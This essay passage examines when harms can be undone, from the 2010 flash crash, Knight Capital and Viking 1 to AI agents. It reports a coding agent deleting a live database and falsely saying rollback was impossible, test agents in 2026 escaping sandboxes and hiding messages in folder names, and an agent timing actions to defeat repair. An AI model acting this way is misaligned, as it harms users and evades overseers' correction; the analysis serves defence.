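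Alexander Turner and colleagues extended the idea in 2019 with attainable utility, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals. It usually penalises a change in either direction, so it could penalise an agent for gaining power as well as for breaking things. Both measures have been hard to apply in their exact form beyond toy problems. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible for a grid of a few dozen squares but not for a stock exchange.

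### Reversal by rule

Some effects, such as those of resigning a chess game, would be easy to reverse physically but are final because people have agreed that they should be. Kasparov resigned the second game of the 1997 match after Deep Blue's 45th move. In the forum thread *Deep Blue*, a participant recalls that several people spent all night running every computer they had to convince everyone that the position was a draw. He says that even the best player on the planet had thought it lost until then. According to The Independent, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team announced on stage during the third game that the machine had spent several minutes examining a queen move that would have saved Kasparov and had judged it a draw.

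Modern engine analysis of the game is less clear than the popular story suggests. In another thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one participant reports that three strong engines score an ending that could have arisen from the game as equal (0.00). Another insists that White wins that ending, and his copy of one of the same engines puts White about seven pawns ahead. An engine's score is not a proof, and neither participant settles what would have happened from the position in which Kasparov resigned. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it "possibly drawn", which seems about right.

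The result stood anyway, and IBM still lists the game as a win for Deep Blue, which took the match 3½ to 2½. A draw would have made the final score 3–3 if the later games had gone the same way, but they probably wouldn't have, since Kasparov never recovered from the shock of that game. Under the rules of chess, a resignation ends the game, and a player who later finds that he misjudged the position has no right to carry on, even though the pieces could be put back in a minute.

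Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling trades. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, told Congress five days later that the Dow Jones index had fallen 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half (*Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, 2010). Some shares fell much further than the index. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the futures market regulator, the CFTC, shows bids for the consulting firm Accenture falling from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Some market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had left one-cent bids as placeholders that they never expected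 anyone to accept.

After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades gave them the authority to do this, according to an SEC order on later rule changes. Schapiro said the cancellations affected 286 securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press article on the regulators' final report, reports that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were canceled.

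The exchanges cancelled the trades without knowing what had caused the crash. Five days later, Schapiro still could not name a single cause. To cancel the trades, officials needed a record of each one, an earlier price to compare it with and the power to act. People can therefore sometimes undo an action long before they understand it.

But the cancellations undid only part of the damage. The regulators' preliminary figures for exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, show about 11,000 trades at more than 60% below the 2:40 price and another 8,000 or so at between 20% and 60% below it. If a fund traded at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 had the trade cancelled, but someone who sold it for $17 lost $23 a share. FOW notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

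Cancelling a trade also takes something from the buyer. A buyer who had paid a penny a share lost only a windfall, unless he had already resold the shares at a normal price, in which case he would now owe shares he didn't have. In their report, the CFTC and SEC asked for more consistent and predictable procedures for cancelling trades. Predictability matters during the crash itself, because people are less willing to buy when they don't know whether their purchases will be cancelled.

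### The same kind of mistake without a rescue

Two years later the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades by mistake and had to bear the cost. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician was installing new software for the system that sent the firm's orders to the exchanges, but copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg after the change. As a result, on the morning of 1 August 2012 the eighth server began sending orders to the market and did not stop.

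In about 45 minutes Knight processed 212 customer orders in this way and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end it held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's trades were as unintended as those of 2010, but they were harder to identify by price. The SEC counted 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing most of the trading, a threshold far below the 60% test of 2010. To the other party, a trade with Knight at 3% above the previous day's price looked like any other. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, but only at whatever price the market offered, so selling them did not fully undo the purchases.

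Knight's staff also tried a rollback. While the orders were still going out, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This exposed the old function on those servers too, and they began to malfunction like the eighth. Going back to an earlier version is a common remedy for a faulty update, but it works only if the earlier version was sound. The officials in 2010 could reverse the effects of the crash without knowing its cause because they had reliable earlier prices. Knight, by contrast, was changing a live system without knowing which part was broken.

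The warning had come early enough to act on. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff did not act on them. The SEC (2013) later found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and in October of the following year it announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The explanation was thorough and useful to other brokers, but it could not recover the money Knight had lost.

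### Undo for software agents

Programs based on language models now take actions as well as write text, and their developers must choose whether to check an action beforehand or repair it afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue for checking afterwards in many cases, because people often find it easier to look at the result of a piece of code than to read the code and predict what it will do. Checking afterwards is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result or has limited the damage in advance. The researchers built a system, GoEx, that tries to make both possible.

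GoEx has two ways of undoing a change to a database. With reversal, the language model writes a second command meant to cancel the first, and GoEx tests the pair on a small mock database before the user decides whether to keep the change. With versioning, the database itself holds a set of changes open until the user confirms them or returns to the previous state. Versioning guarantees that unconfirmed changes can be undone, but it is slower and can make other users wait. Reversal lets everyone keep working, but it depends on the model having written the right command.

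Ordinary mistakes can make a reversal fail. Deleting a message seems to be the opposite of sending one in Slack, an office messaging service, but the delete command may also need to specify how many messages to delete. GoEx records which reversals have worked, so in principle the model can be wrong about each one only once. That is acceptable for chat messages, but not for a company's only copy of its customer records, where one failed reversal could mean permanent data loss. Patil and colleagues allow for this by letting developers who need a guarantee restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have checked themselves.

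Versioning works partly because it delays when a change becomes final. It is close to review in advance, except that the user sees the finished result instead of a proposal before confirming it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still restore, much as Kasparov resigned a position he could probably have held. The agent that had done the damage was also Lemkin's first source of advice on whether he could repair it, and users in that position have good reason to check for themselves.

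A successful restoration can still lose work or take a lot of effort. Patil and colleagues point out that the results of an agent's actions may take time to appear, and that people and programs may build on a mistake in the meantime. Suppose an agent puts the wrong prices into a shop's database on Monday and someone notices on Thursday. If the owner restores Monday morning's copy, the prices will be right but three days of orders will be gone. To keep the orders, someone has to work out which entries the agent changed and what depended on them, and there is more to work out the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

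Whether someone can undo an action depends on how much control they have over the system. A database administrator can restore almost anything, while a Gmail user can undo only what Gmail allows. GoEx can get around some of these limits by copying an email before deleting it, but a copy doesn't help once it has sent an email to the wrong person. For such actions, its developers limit the possible damage instead, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it.

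Newer systems treat recovery as part of the basic design. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's actions) whose designers hold that an agent's autonomy should be considered together with its authority, its accountability and the possibility of recovery. One of the threats they list is an agent that changes files outside its task. *Agent libOS* (2026) goes further by testing whether the system's state converges during recovery and how much searching this takes. The tests do not measure how long recovery takes, which is what matters most to someone trying to get a hospital's records back before the morning shift, and the paper makes no claim about speed. The main tests also use scripted plans, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out the strange things a real model might do.

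### When the action damages the means of repair

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and the engineers lost contact with the lander and could not fix the error.

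The lander could not receive a correction because its antenna was pointing the wrong way. The engineers estimated where the antenna was pointing and tried several ways of regaining contact, but none worked. They had a good idea of what had gone wrong, but no technician could reach the lander on Mars, so they could reload the missing software only through the antenna.

The update ended the mission because it damaged the channel that engineers needed to correct their errors. If it had overwritten the software for a camera instead, the mistake would have been just as careless and perhaps just as large, but the engineers would probably have lost some pictures and sent another update.

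This suggests testing any proposed action by whether it could change the things people would need to put it right if it went wrong. For a lander, these include the radio link, the power supply and the software that controls them. For a company's database, they include the backups, the passwords needed to reach them and somebody who knows how to restore them. If an agent deletes the database but can't reach the backups, the damage is disruptive but recoverable, whereas if the same password opens both, one bad command could destroy the data and the means of recovering it.

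One could object that the Viking engineers would have approved their own update under this test, because they thought they were changing how a battery discharged, which has nothing to do with an antenna. The test is useful only if it covers everything an action could change, whatever its purpose. Any update that could write to the memory holding the antenna software would then fail, including many harmless ones. That is a real drawback, but engineers could still send such updates if they rehearsed them on a duplicate lander first, or kept a spare copy of the pointing software where updates can't overwrite it.

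The damage to Viking 1's antenna was accidental, but an opponent has good reason to target the repair channel deliberately. The organisers of a coup usually try to seize the broadcasters, the ministries and the army's communications early, because other people would use these to reverse the coup. The gridworld agent did something similar on a small scale when it disabled its off switch, although it did so only because of a badly chosen penalty, not to defeat an opponent. An observer who can't follow a smarter agent's plan may still notice that the agent is about to gain control of the backups, so the test is useful even under Vingean uncertainty, as long as the observer knows where the repair channel is.

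An action can pass the test and still be irreversible, because no repair channel can undo some losses. Nobody can make people forget a secret they have read. Sometimes the owner can make the secret worthless, as when a bank replaces a stolen card number, but a patient can't replace a medical history, and a government can't cancel a weapon design that its enemies have copied. When a loss can't be undone, it is well worth waiting before acting. Death is the clearest example. A court that discovers its mistake after an execution can quash the conviction, correct its records and compensate the family, but it can't bring the prisoner back to life.

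## Whether understanding arrives before the chance of repair is gone

People can repair some losses only for a limited time. A bank can often recall a fraudulent payment while the money is still in the thief's account, but not after he has withdrawn it in cash.

Hindsight can restore the position only if the response lag is shorter than the window for repair:

noticing + understanding + acting < window for repair

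The lag and the time available for repair both start when someone takes the action.
Starting the lag at the first visible damage would make a slow response look quick. Acting includes the time a repair needs to take effect. The three parts of the lag can overlap, and people can sometimes skip the second, understanding the cause, as the stock exchanges did in 2010 when they cancelled trades without knowing what had caused the crash.

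It is usually easier to measure how long understanding took than how long repair remained possible. Logs record when an alarm went off. To find out when repair stopped being possible, investigators have to work out what would have happened if someone had tried it at various times, and they can easily get this wrong.

### Two breaches in 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers. The dates of two of these cases are unusually well documented. In one, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with some of its models' usual safeguards switched off, and the agents searched the internet for the answers. In the other, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public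 health insurance scheme.

The dates of the attack come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates for the portal come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. The portal dates are in eastern Australian time, so the breach of 19 June happened on 18 June in UTC.

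| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| The affected organisation notices | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI links the breach to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Harm | Agents copied private code, credentials and some private data | An agent read non-public files and settings and left a small test file |
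| Repairs | Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, with repairs already under way |
| Fullest account so far | 26 August | 23 November |

Hugging Face did most of its repairs without knowing who had attacked it. In its 16 July disclosure, the company said it still did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies' teams connected.

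This response was in time for some purposes and too late for others. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it could replace stolen credentials. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that five datasets were the only customer content the agents reached. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and once they had copied that code, Hugging Face could no longer keep it secret. It could still protect its users for at least several days after that.

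Hugging Face also couldn't stop the agents at their source. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and by then the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's network.

In the Medicare case, the agency that could make the repair learned of the breach well after OpenAI did. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, during a review of billions of past runs. It waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and then wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, bringing the whole lag to 88 days. The prime minister, whose office heard nine days after the email arrived, criticised the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

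Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to a parliamentary inquiry in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to tell them while it had only partial information. OpenAI made a common mistake in responding to incidents by trying to finish understanding what had happened before anyone began to act, although Services Australia needed to know very little to start checking its own portal.

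Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, reports that in November Australia accepted a review's recommendation to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. The government plans to put this into law next year. If OpenAI had reported the breach on the day it recorded it, the lag would have been 59 days instead of 88, so most of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach.

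The 83-day lag seems to have done little damage. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. But this was luck, since Services Australia did nothing during that time that would have stopped a worse intruder from using the same flaw.

By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, which had done things their users did not intend. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

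### Where the time went

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first relevant message appeared on 12 May, when an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. The server gradually became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

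On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the same server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator-level control, so they took the server offline and rebuilt it. This incidentally erased the message board, but the leaders handling the incident did not realise how important the board had been. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day the agents were back on the internet and had built a new board, and three days after that they were inside Hugging Face.

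Somebody noticed the behaviour after about two weeks, and the company took another eight weeks to understand it. The responders of 27 June had most of the facts, including which test was responsible. They seem to have treated the behaviour as a network nuisance caused by a test, when it was also evidence of what the agents would do with more access. More alarms would not have helped them much to recognise this.

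This account of the missed warnings is mostly OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes May, June and the first alarms.

OpenAI says its present monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody was running such a monitor on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI also says it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the present system includes those improvements, its success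 on the July records may partly reflect what OpenAI learned from them, and it might take longer to spot a different attack.

Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, which seems sensible because time spent finding one delays understanding.

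People can also act before they understand. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause at about 12:33 would have come before the agents read the secrets. The rule might not have applied, though, because the alarm was about unusual use of credentials and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face.

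The rule works because a mistaken pause in a laboratory test does little harm. A hospital could not switch off its records system whenever an alarm went unexplained for half an hour, so it would have to understand more about the alarm before acting, and its lag would be longer.

### An agent that picks its moment

The agents of 2026 were looking for test answers and health statistics, and nothing suggests that they timed their actions to make repair difficult. A hostile agent would have good reason to consider how long the effects of each action would stay repairable, and a simple calculation shows how much difference this could make.

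Suppose that after an ordinary accident the response lag averages 10 days and the window for repair averages 30. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the two are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that each is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted. On a typical day the defenders have roughly a 1 in 10 chance of finishing their response, and the window has roughly a 1 in 30 chance of closing. The defenders are therefore three times as likely to come first:

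P(in time) = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/30) = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%

Now suppose an agent can choose among ten equally useful actions, each with its own independent window, and takes the one with the shortest window. That window lasts 30/10 = 3 days on average, so the defenders' chance falls to 3 / (3 + 10), or about 23%.

| Average response lag | In time after an accident | In time against the shortest of ten windows |
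|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 75% | 23% |
| 5 days | 86% | 37.5% |
| 1 day | 97% | 75% |

Halving the lag would help, but the defenders would still lose more often than not. They would need to respond ten times as fast to get back to the 75% success rate they had against accidents.

The result depends on the assumptions, some of which favor the defenders. An exponential lag includes many very quick responses, which are the ones that arrive in time when windows are short. If the defenders always took exactly ten days, they would be in time after 72% of accidents but against only 4% of chosen actions. The agent might also be able to predict how long the defenders would take to respond to each action. If it knew every lag and every window, and these were all independent, it would fail only when the defenders would have been in time for all ten actions. The chance of that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

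Other assumptions overstate the agent's advantage. Real windows are rarely independent. If one good set of backups protects a company against all ten actions, the ten windows may be nearly the same length, and the agent gains little by choosing among them. The agent may also misjudge the windows, or find that the action with the shortest window achieves less than the others. If the agent had only three options, the defenders' chance would be 50%.

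Still, a record of accidents will usually overstate how safe an organisation is from an agent that can choose how and when to attack. A company that has recovered from 75 of its last 100 accidents has learned how well it does with an ordinary amount of time for repair, but an opponent will look for attacks that leave less. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, apparently by coincidence, but an agent that wanted a slow response could have waited for a public holiday. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

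### The point of no return

In aviation, the point of no return is the point on a long flight after which the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to return to its departure airport. Passengers notice nothing when they cross it. If something goes wrong an hour later, they may understand the problem completely and still be unable to turn back.

In *The date of AI takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who want to prevent a takeover should care most about the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That day, when the chance of repair ends, could come years before any AI visibly takes control.

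Suppose a country hands its pensions office over to AI systems, which do the job well. The officials who knew the old procedures retire one by one. In the twelfth year, auditors discover that the systems have been quietly resisting changes to their own instructions. The auditors explain the problem very well, but the government can't switch the systems off because nobody else can pay the next month's pensions. Its last real chance to do so was perhaps in the eighth year, when it still had enough trained staff to run the office by hand, but nothing went visibly wrong that year.

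Even with hindsight, people could disagree about the date. One historian might choose the sixth year, because by then the remaining staff would have struggled to cope, while another might say that a rich enough government could still have retrained people in the tenth. Kokotajlo's definition depends on the word "significantly", and the ability to repair something usually declines gradually.

A more serious objection is that if the point of no return can pass without visible signs, anyone can claim that it already has, and the claim is hard to disprove. Such a claim is useful only if it specifies which repair is no longer possible, so that someone can try it. The government in the example could run the pensions office by hand for one week every year. If the staff manage it, the point of no return has not passed for that repair. If they fail in a later year, the government finds out while it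 can still do something.

Using the invented figures from the last calculation, suppose the defenders still average ten days, but the damage stays hidden for the first 30 days and they can't begin until it appears. The window has about a 37% chance of lasting that long. If it does, the defenders have their usual 75% chance, so their overall chance is about 28%. Thirty days of not knowing is almost as bad for them as facing an agent with ten options, even though no opponent chooses anything in this version.

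### Failures that nobody notices

All of this assumes that somebody eventually notices. Many people expect large failures, at least, to be obvious, so they think AI developers will have time to correct them as long as progress is not too sudden.

Everyday products give some reason for doubt. A portable air conditioner with a single hose cools the air in front of it and blows hot air out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in through gaps elsewhere in the house to replace the air that was blown out. Many buyers are satisfied because they judge the machine by standing in front of it, and they won't discover the problem by owning it for longer. Time helps people find a fault only if something eventually happens that they would recognise as a sign of it.

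The example has its limits. The machine does cool the room, the loss is moderate, and engineers understand it well enough that official American ratings partly account for it. A specialist with a thermometer can easily find a fault that most users miss. Everyone would probably notice a really large fault, such as the machine heating the house, within a day.

That last point is weaker for AI systems. Developers train many systems partly on people's judgments of their output, so the training rewards whatever looks good to those people. This tends to remove the faults they can see, while the ones they can't see may remain or grow. A more capable system could look good in more situations, so the size of a failure would become a poorer guide to its visibility. The time for noticing, in the formula at the start of this section, would then have no upper limit, and it would not matter how quickly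 people could understand and act.

The usual reply is that weaker systems will fail visibly first. A system will probably try to deceive people before it can do so well, and its clumsy attempts will warn developers while the damage is still small. The agents at OpenAI fit this description rather well, and catching them took no special skill. They left messages where staff could read them, wrote down their doubts about whether their actions were allowed, and crashed the server they depended on.

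But OpenAI's staff saw the clumsy attempts and carried on with the tests. The reply holds only if early failures leave visible signs and the people who see them respond to what they mean. In this case the signs were visible, but staff did not act on what they meant until after the attack. In the company's first repair, responders blocked the route they knew about, but the agents soon found others and replaced their notes with messages hidden in folder names. Developers who remove only the signs they can see may be left with the same behaviour in a form that is harder to spot. How much such warnings can teach about more capable systems depends on how similar those systems are to the earlier ones.

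The Medicare breach fits the reply less well. Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The evidence existed the whole time, but in an overseas company's records. To find similar cases, OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

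The accident record therefore has a second bias, besides the one from an opponent's choice of moment, because it contains only the failures that somebody found. Suppose an organisation knows of 100 breaches and repaired 75 of them in time, but never noticed another 50 that also needed repair. Its true success rate is 75 out of 150, or 50%, and studying the 100 known cases more carefully would not reveal this. The organisation would have to search for the missing breaches, as OpenAI did, or plant harmless ones and count how many its staff find.

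## Whether the losing side can still respond after a surprise

Someone who understands an attack within minutes still needs the means to respond. Some surprises, like the capture of a queen in chess, only give the attacker an advantage. Others remove the victim's ability to respond, so they can use the lesson only in another contest, if they get one.

Most attacks do some of each. How useful late understanding will be depends on what the victim has left, which may have little to do with how much he has lost.

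### Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian airfields

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. They killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. But the fleet's aircraft carriers were elsewhere, and the attackers left the fuel stores and repair yards almost untouched. Six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. Six months after the attack, at the Battle of Midway, American aircraft sank four of the six carriers that had launched it.

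On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields. In about three hours they destroyed roughly 300 aircraft, most of Egypt's air force, nearly all of them on the ground. They also bombed the runways to stop the remaining planes from taking off. Egypt still had a large army in the Sinai desert, but it had to fight without air cover, and Israel took the whole peninsula within a week.

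Neither attack was hard to understand afterwards. The Egyptians had parked their planes in the open, and they later built concrete shelters for them. The shelters could help in another war, but they came too late for the planes already destroyed. The Americans could use their lessons in the same war, because their shipyards and aircraft factories were out of Japan's reach and they had years to replace what they had lost.

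The carriers' absence from Pearl Harbor was partly luck. If Japan had sunk them too, the United States would have fared much worse in 1942, though it would probably still have outbuilt Japan eventually. Egypt rebuilt its air force with new Soviet aircraft and went to war again in 1973. An attack can therefore leave a country unable to respond during one war but able to fight a later one.

### Why warnings are a poor substitute

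A country that expects an attack can move its ships or scatter its planes, but Pearl Harbor is the standard reason for doubting that good warning makes the ability to respond afterwards less important. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) tried to explain how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared.

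Wohlstetter's answer, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, is that analysts could not pick out the reports that mattered from a mass of incomplete and conflicting ones, which she called noise. Some reports pointed to Pearl Harbor, but others pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had also made people less watchful. After the attack, anyone could find the relevant reports in the files because they knew which target to look for, which is the hindsight effect that Fischhoff found.

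American planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. They were right that Japan could not win, but it attacked anyway. An opponent may attack even when the victim can respond, so a country confident of eventually winning still has reason to guard its harbours.

In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), the political scientist Richard Betts blames leaders more than analysts for surprises. Leaders often receive a warning but hesitate to act on it, because mobilising an army is expensive and may provoke the war they hope to avoid. OpenAI's staff behaved a little like this in June 2026, when they traced an alarm to their own agents and let the test continue. If Betts is right, better intelligence would prevent fewer surprises than one might expect, and a country needs forces that can respond even when its leaders have ignored every warning.

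### Forces built to respond late

The United States answered Pearl Harbor by mobilising its industry over several years. Nuclear weapons made such a response much harder. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that they favour surprise and the forces a country already has, while the West's advantage lay in what it could mobilise later.

Most commentators at the time thought that nuclear weapons had made a great war nearly impossible, because any attacker would be destroyed in return. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads on missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside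 the crater, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter defined it as the ability to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explains its value with a gunfight in the Old West. A revolver let either man kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die. Each therefore had a reason to shoot first, and more reason because he knew the other was thinking the same way. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first.

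Schelling adds that a country with such forces has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. Its leaders can wait until the bombs have landed, or until it is clear that there are none. Second-strike forces therefore let people find out what has happened while they can still respond. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005, a reprint of a 1960 essay) describes the aim as making these forces more secure, less prone to accidents and less dependent on striking quickly to avoid destruction.

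Commanders can more easily act before they understand a warning if they can call off the response. The US Air Force could send its bombers towards their targets on an ambiguous warning, with orders to turn back unless told to continue. Commanders couldn't reliably recall a missile, so they would need much clearer evidence before launching one.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of course notes, gives a simple measure of the pressure to go first. Let D₁ be the damage the United States could do by striking first and D₂ the damage it could do after absorbing a Soviet first strike, and let d₁ and d₂ be the same quantities for the Soviet Union. Each side's penalty for waiting is the difference between its two figures, and the instability of the balance is the product:

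(D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂)

Suppose each side could do 100 units of damage by going first but only 10 by going second. Multiplying the two sides' advantages from going first gives an instability of 90 × 90 = 8,100. If both protect their weapons well enough to do 90 units of damage second, it falls to 10 × 10 = 100. The measure is also zero when only one side has any weapons, so the years of American monopoly count as perfectly stable. That makes sense as a measure of the pressure to strike first, but this kind of stability does not protect the side that cannot respond.

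A second strike also differs from the American response to Pearl Harbor because it does not repair anything. Wohlstetter knew of no dependable way to avoid enormous damage to cities in a surprise nuclear attack except to prevent the war. Retaliation is useful before an attack, when the expectation of it can deter the attacker. If the attack comes anyway, the victim's leaders may understand it perfectly and be able to respond, but their cities will still be in ruins.

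### Counting what would survive

Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and each has a 10% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. On average, ten will survive. The chance that all of them are destroyed is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so at least one almost certainly survives.

Now suppose every launcher needs an order sent over one command link, and the attack destroys the link half the time. The chance of any response is 0.5 × 0.99997, or about 50%. Adding a separate link would raise that chance, while buying more launchers would hardly change it.

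| Launchers | Command links | Chance that at least one launcher can fire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None needed | 65% |
| 100 | None needed | 99.997% |
| 100 | One | 50% |
| 1,000 | One | 50% |
| 100 | Two, failing independently | 75% |
| 100 | Four, failing independently | 94% |

One surviving launcher may not be enough either. An average of ten survive, but if the country needs at least ten to deter an attack, its chance of having them is only about 55%, even leaving the link aside.

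Schelling makes a similar calculation from the attacker's side. He supposes that a country wants 100 missiles left after an attack and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. One shot at every target leaves half of them, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth. To reduce a force of *N* missiles to 100, the attacker must fire about *N* × log₂(*N*/100). The attacker needs 200 missiles against a force of 200, 800 against 400 and 2,400 against 800. Doubling the force more than doubles the number of missiles the attacker needs, so Schelling concludes that a treaty allowing each side more missiles could be safer than one allowing fewer.

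He warns that this picture is greatly simplified. The arithmetic works only if the attacker has to destroy each missile separately. An attacker who can cut a shared command link doesn't have to pay for 2,400 missiles, and the defender's 600 extra launchers are mostly a waste of money.

Wohlstetter avoided this mistake by listing six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime.
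2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its commanders must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must have enough fuel to reach the enemy.
5. It must penetrate the enemy's active defences, such as fighters and missiles.
6. It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these hurdles is useless, and no weapon was best at all of them. The new Polaris submarines would be very hard to find, but the enemy might jam long-distance messages to them or destroy the centres that sent the orders. Their missiles were also small and rather inaccurate, so they would do less damage to sheltered targets. The third hurdle requires political authority as well as radio. When France fell in 1940, most of its navy was intact, but the government had decided to stop fighting.

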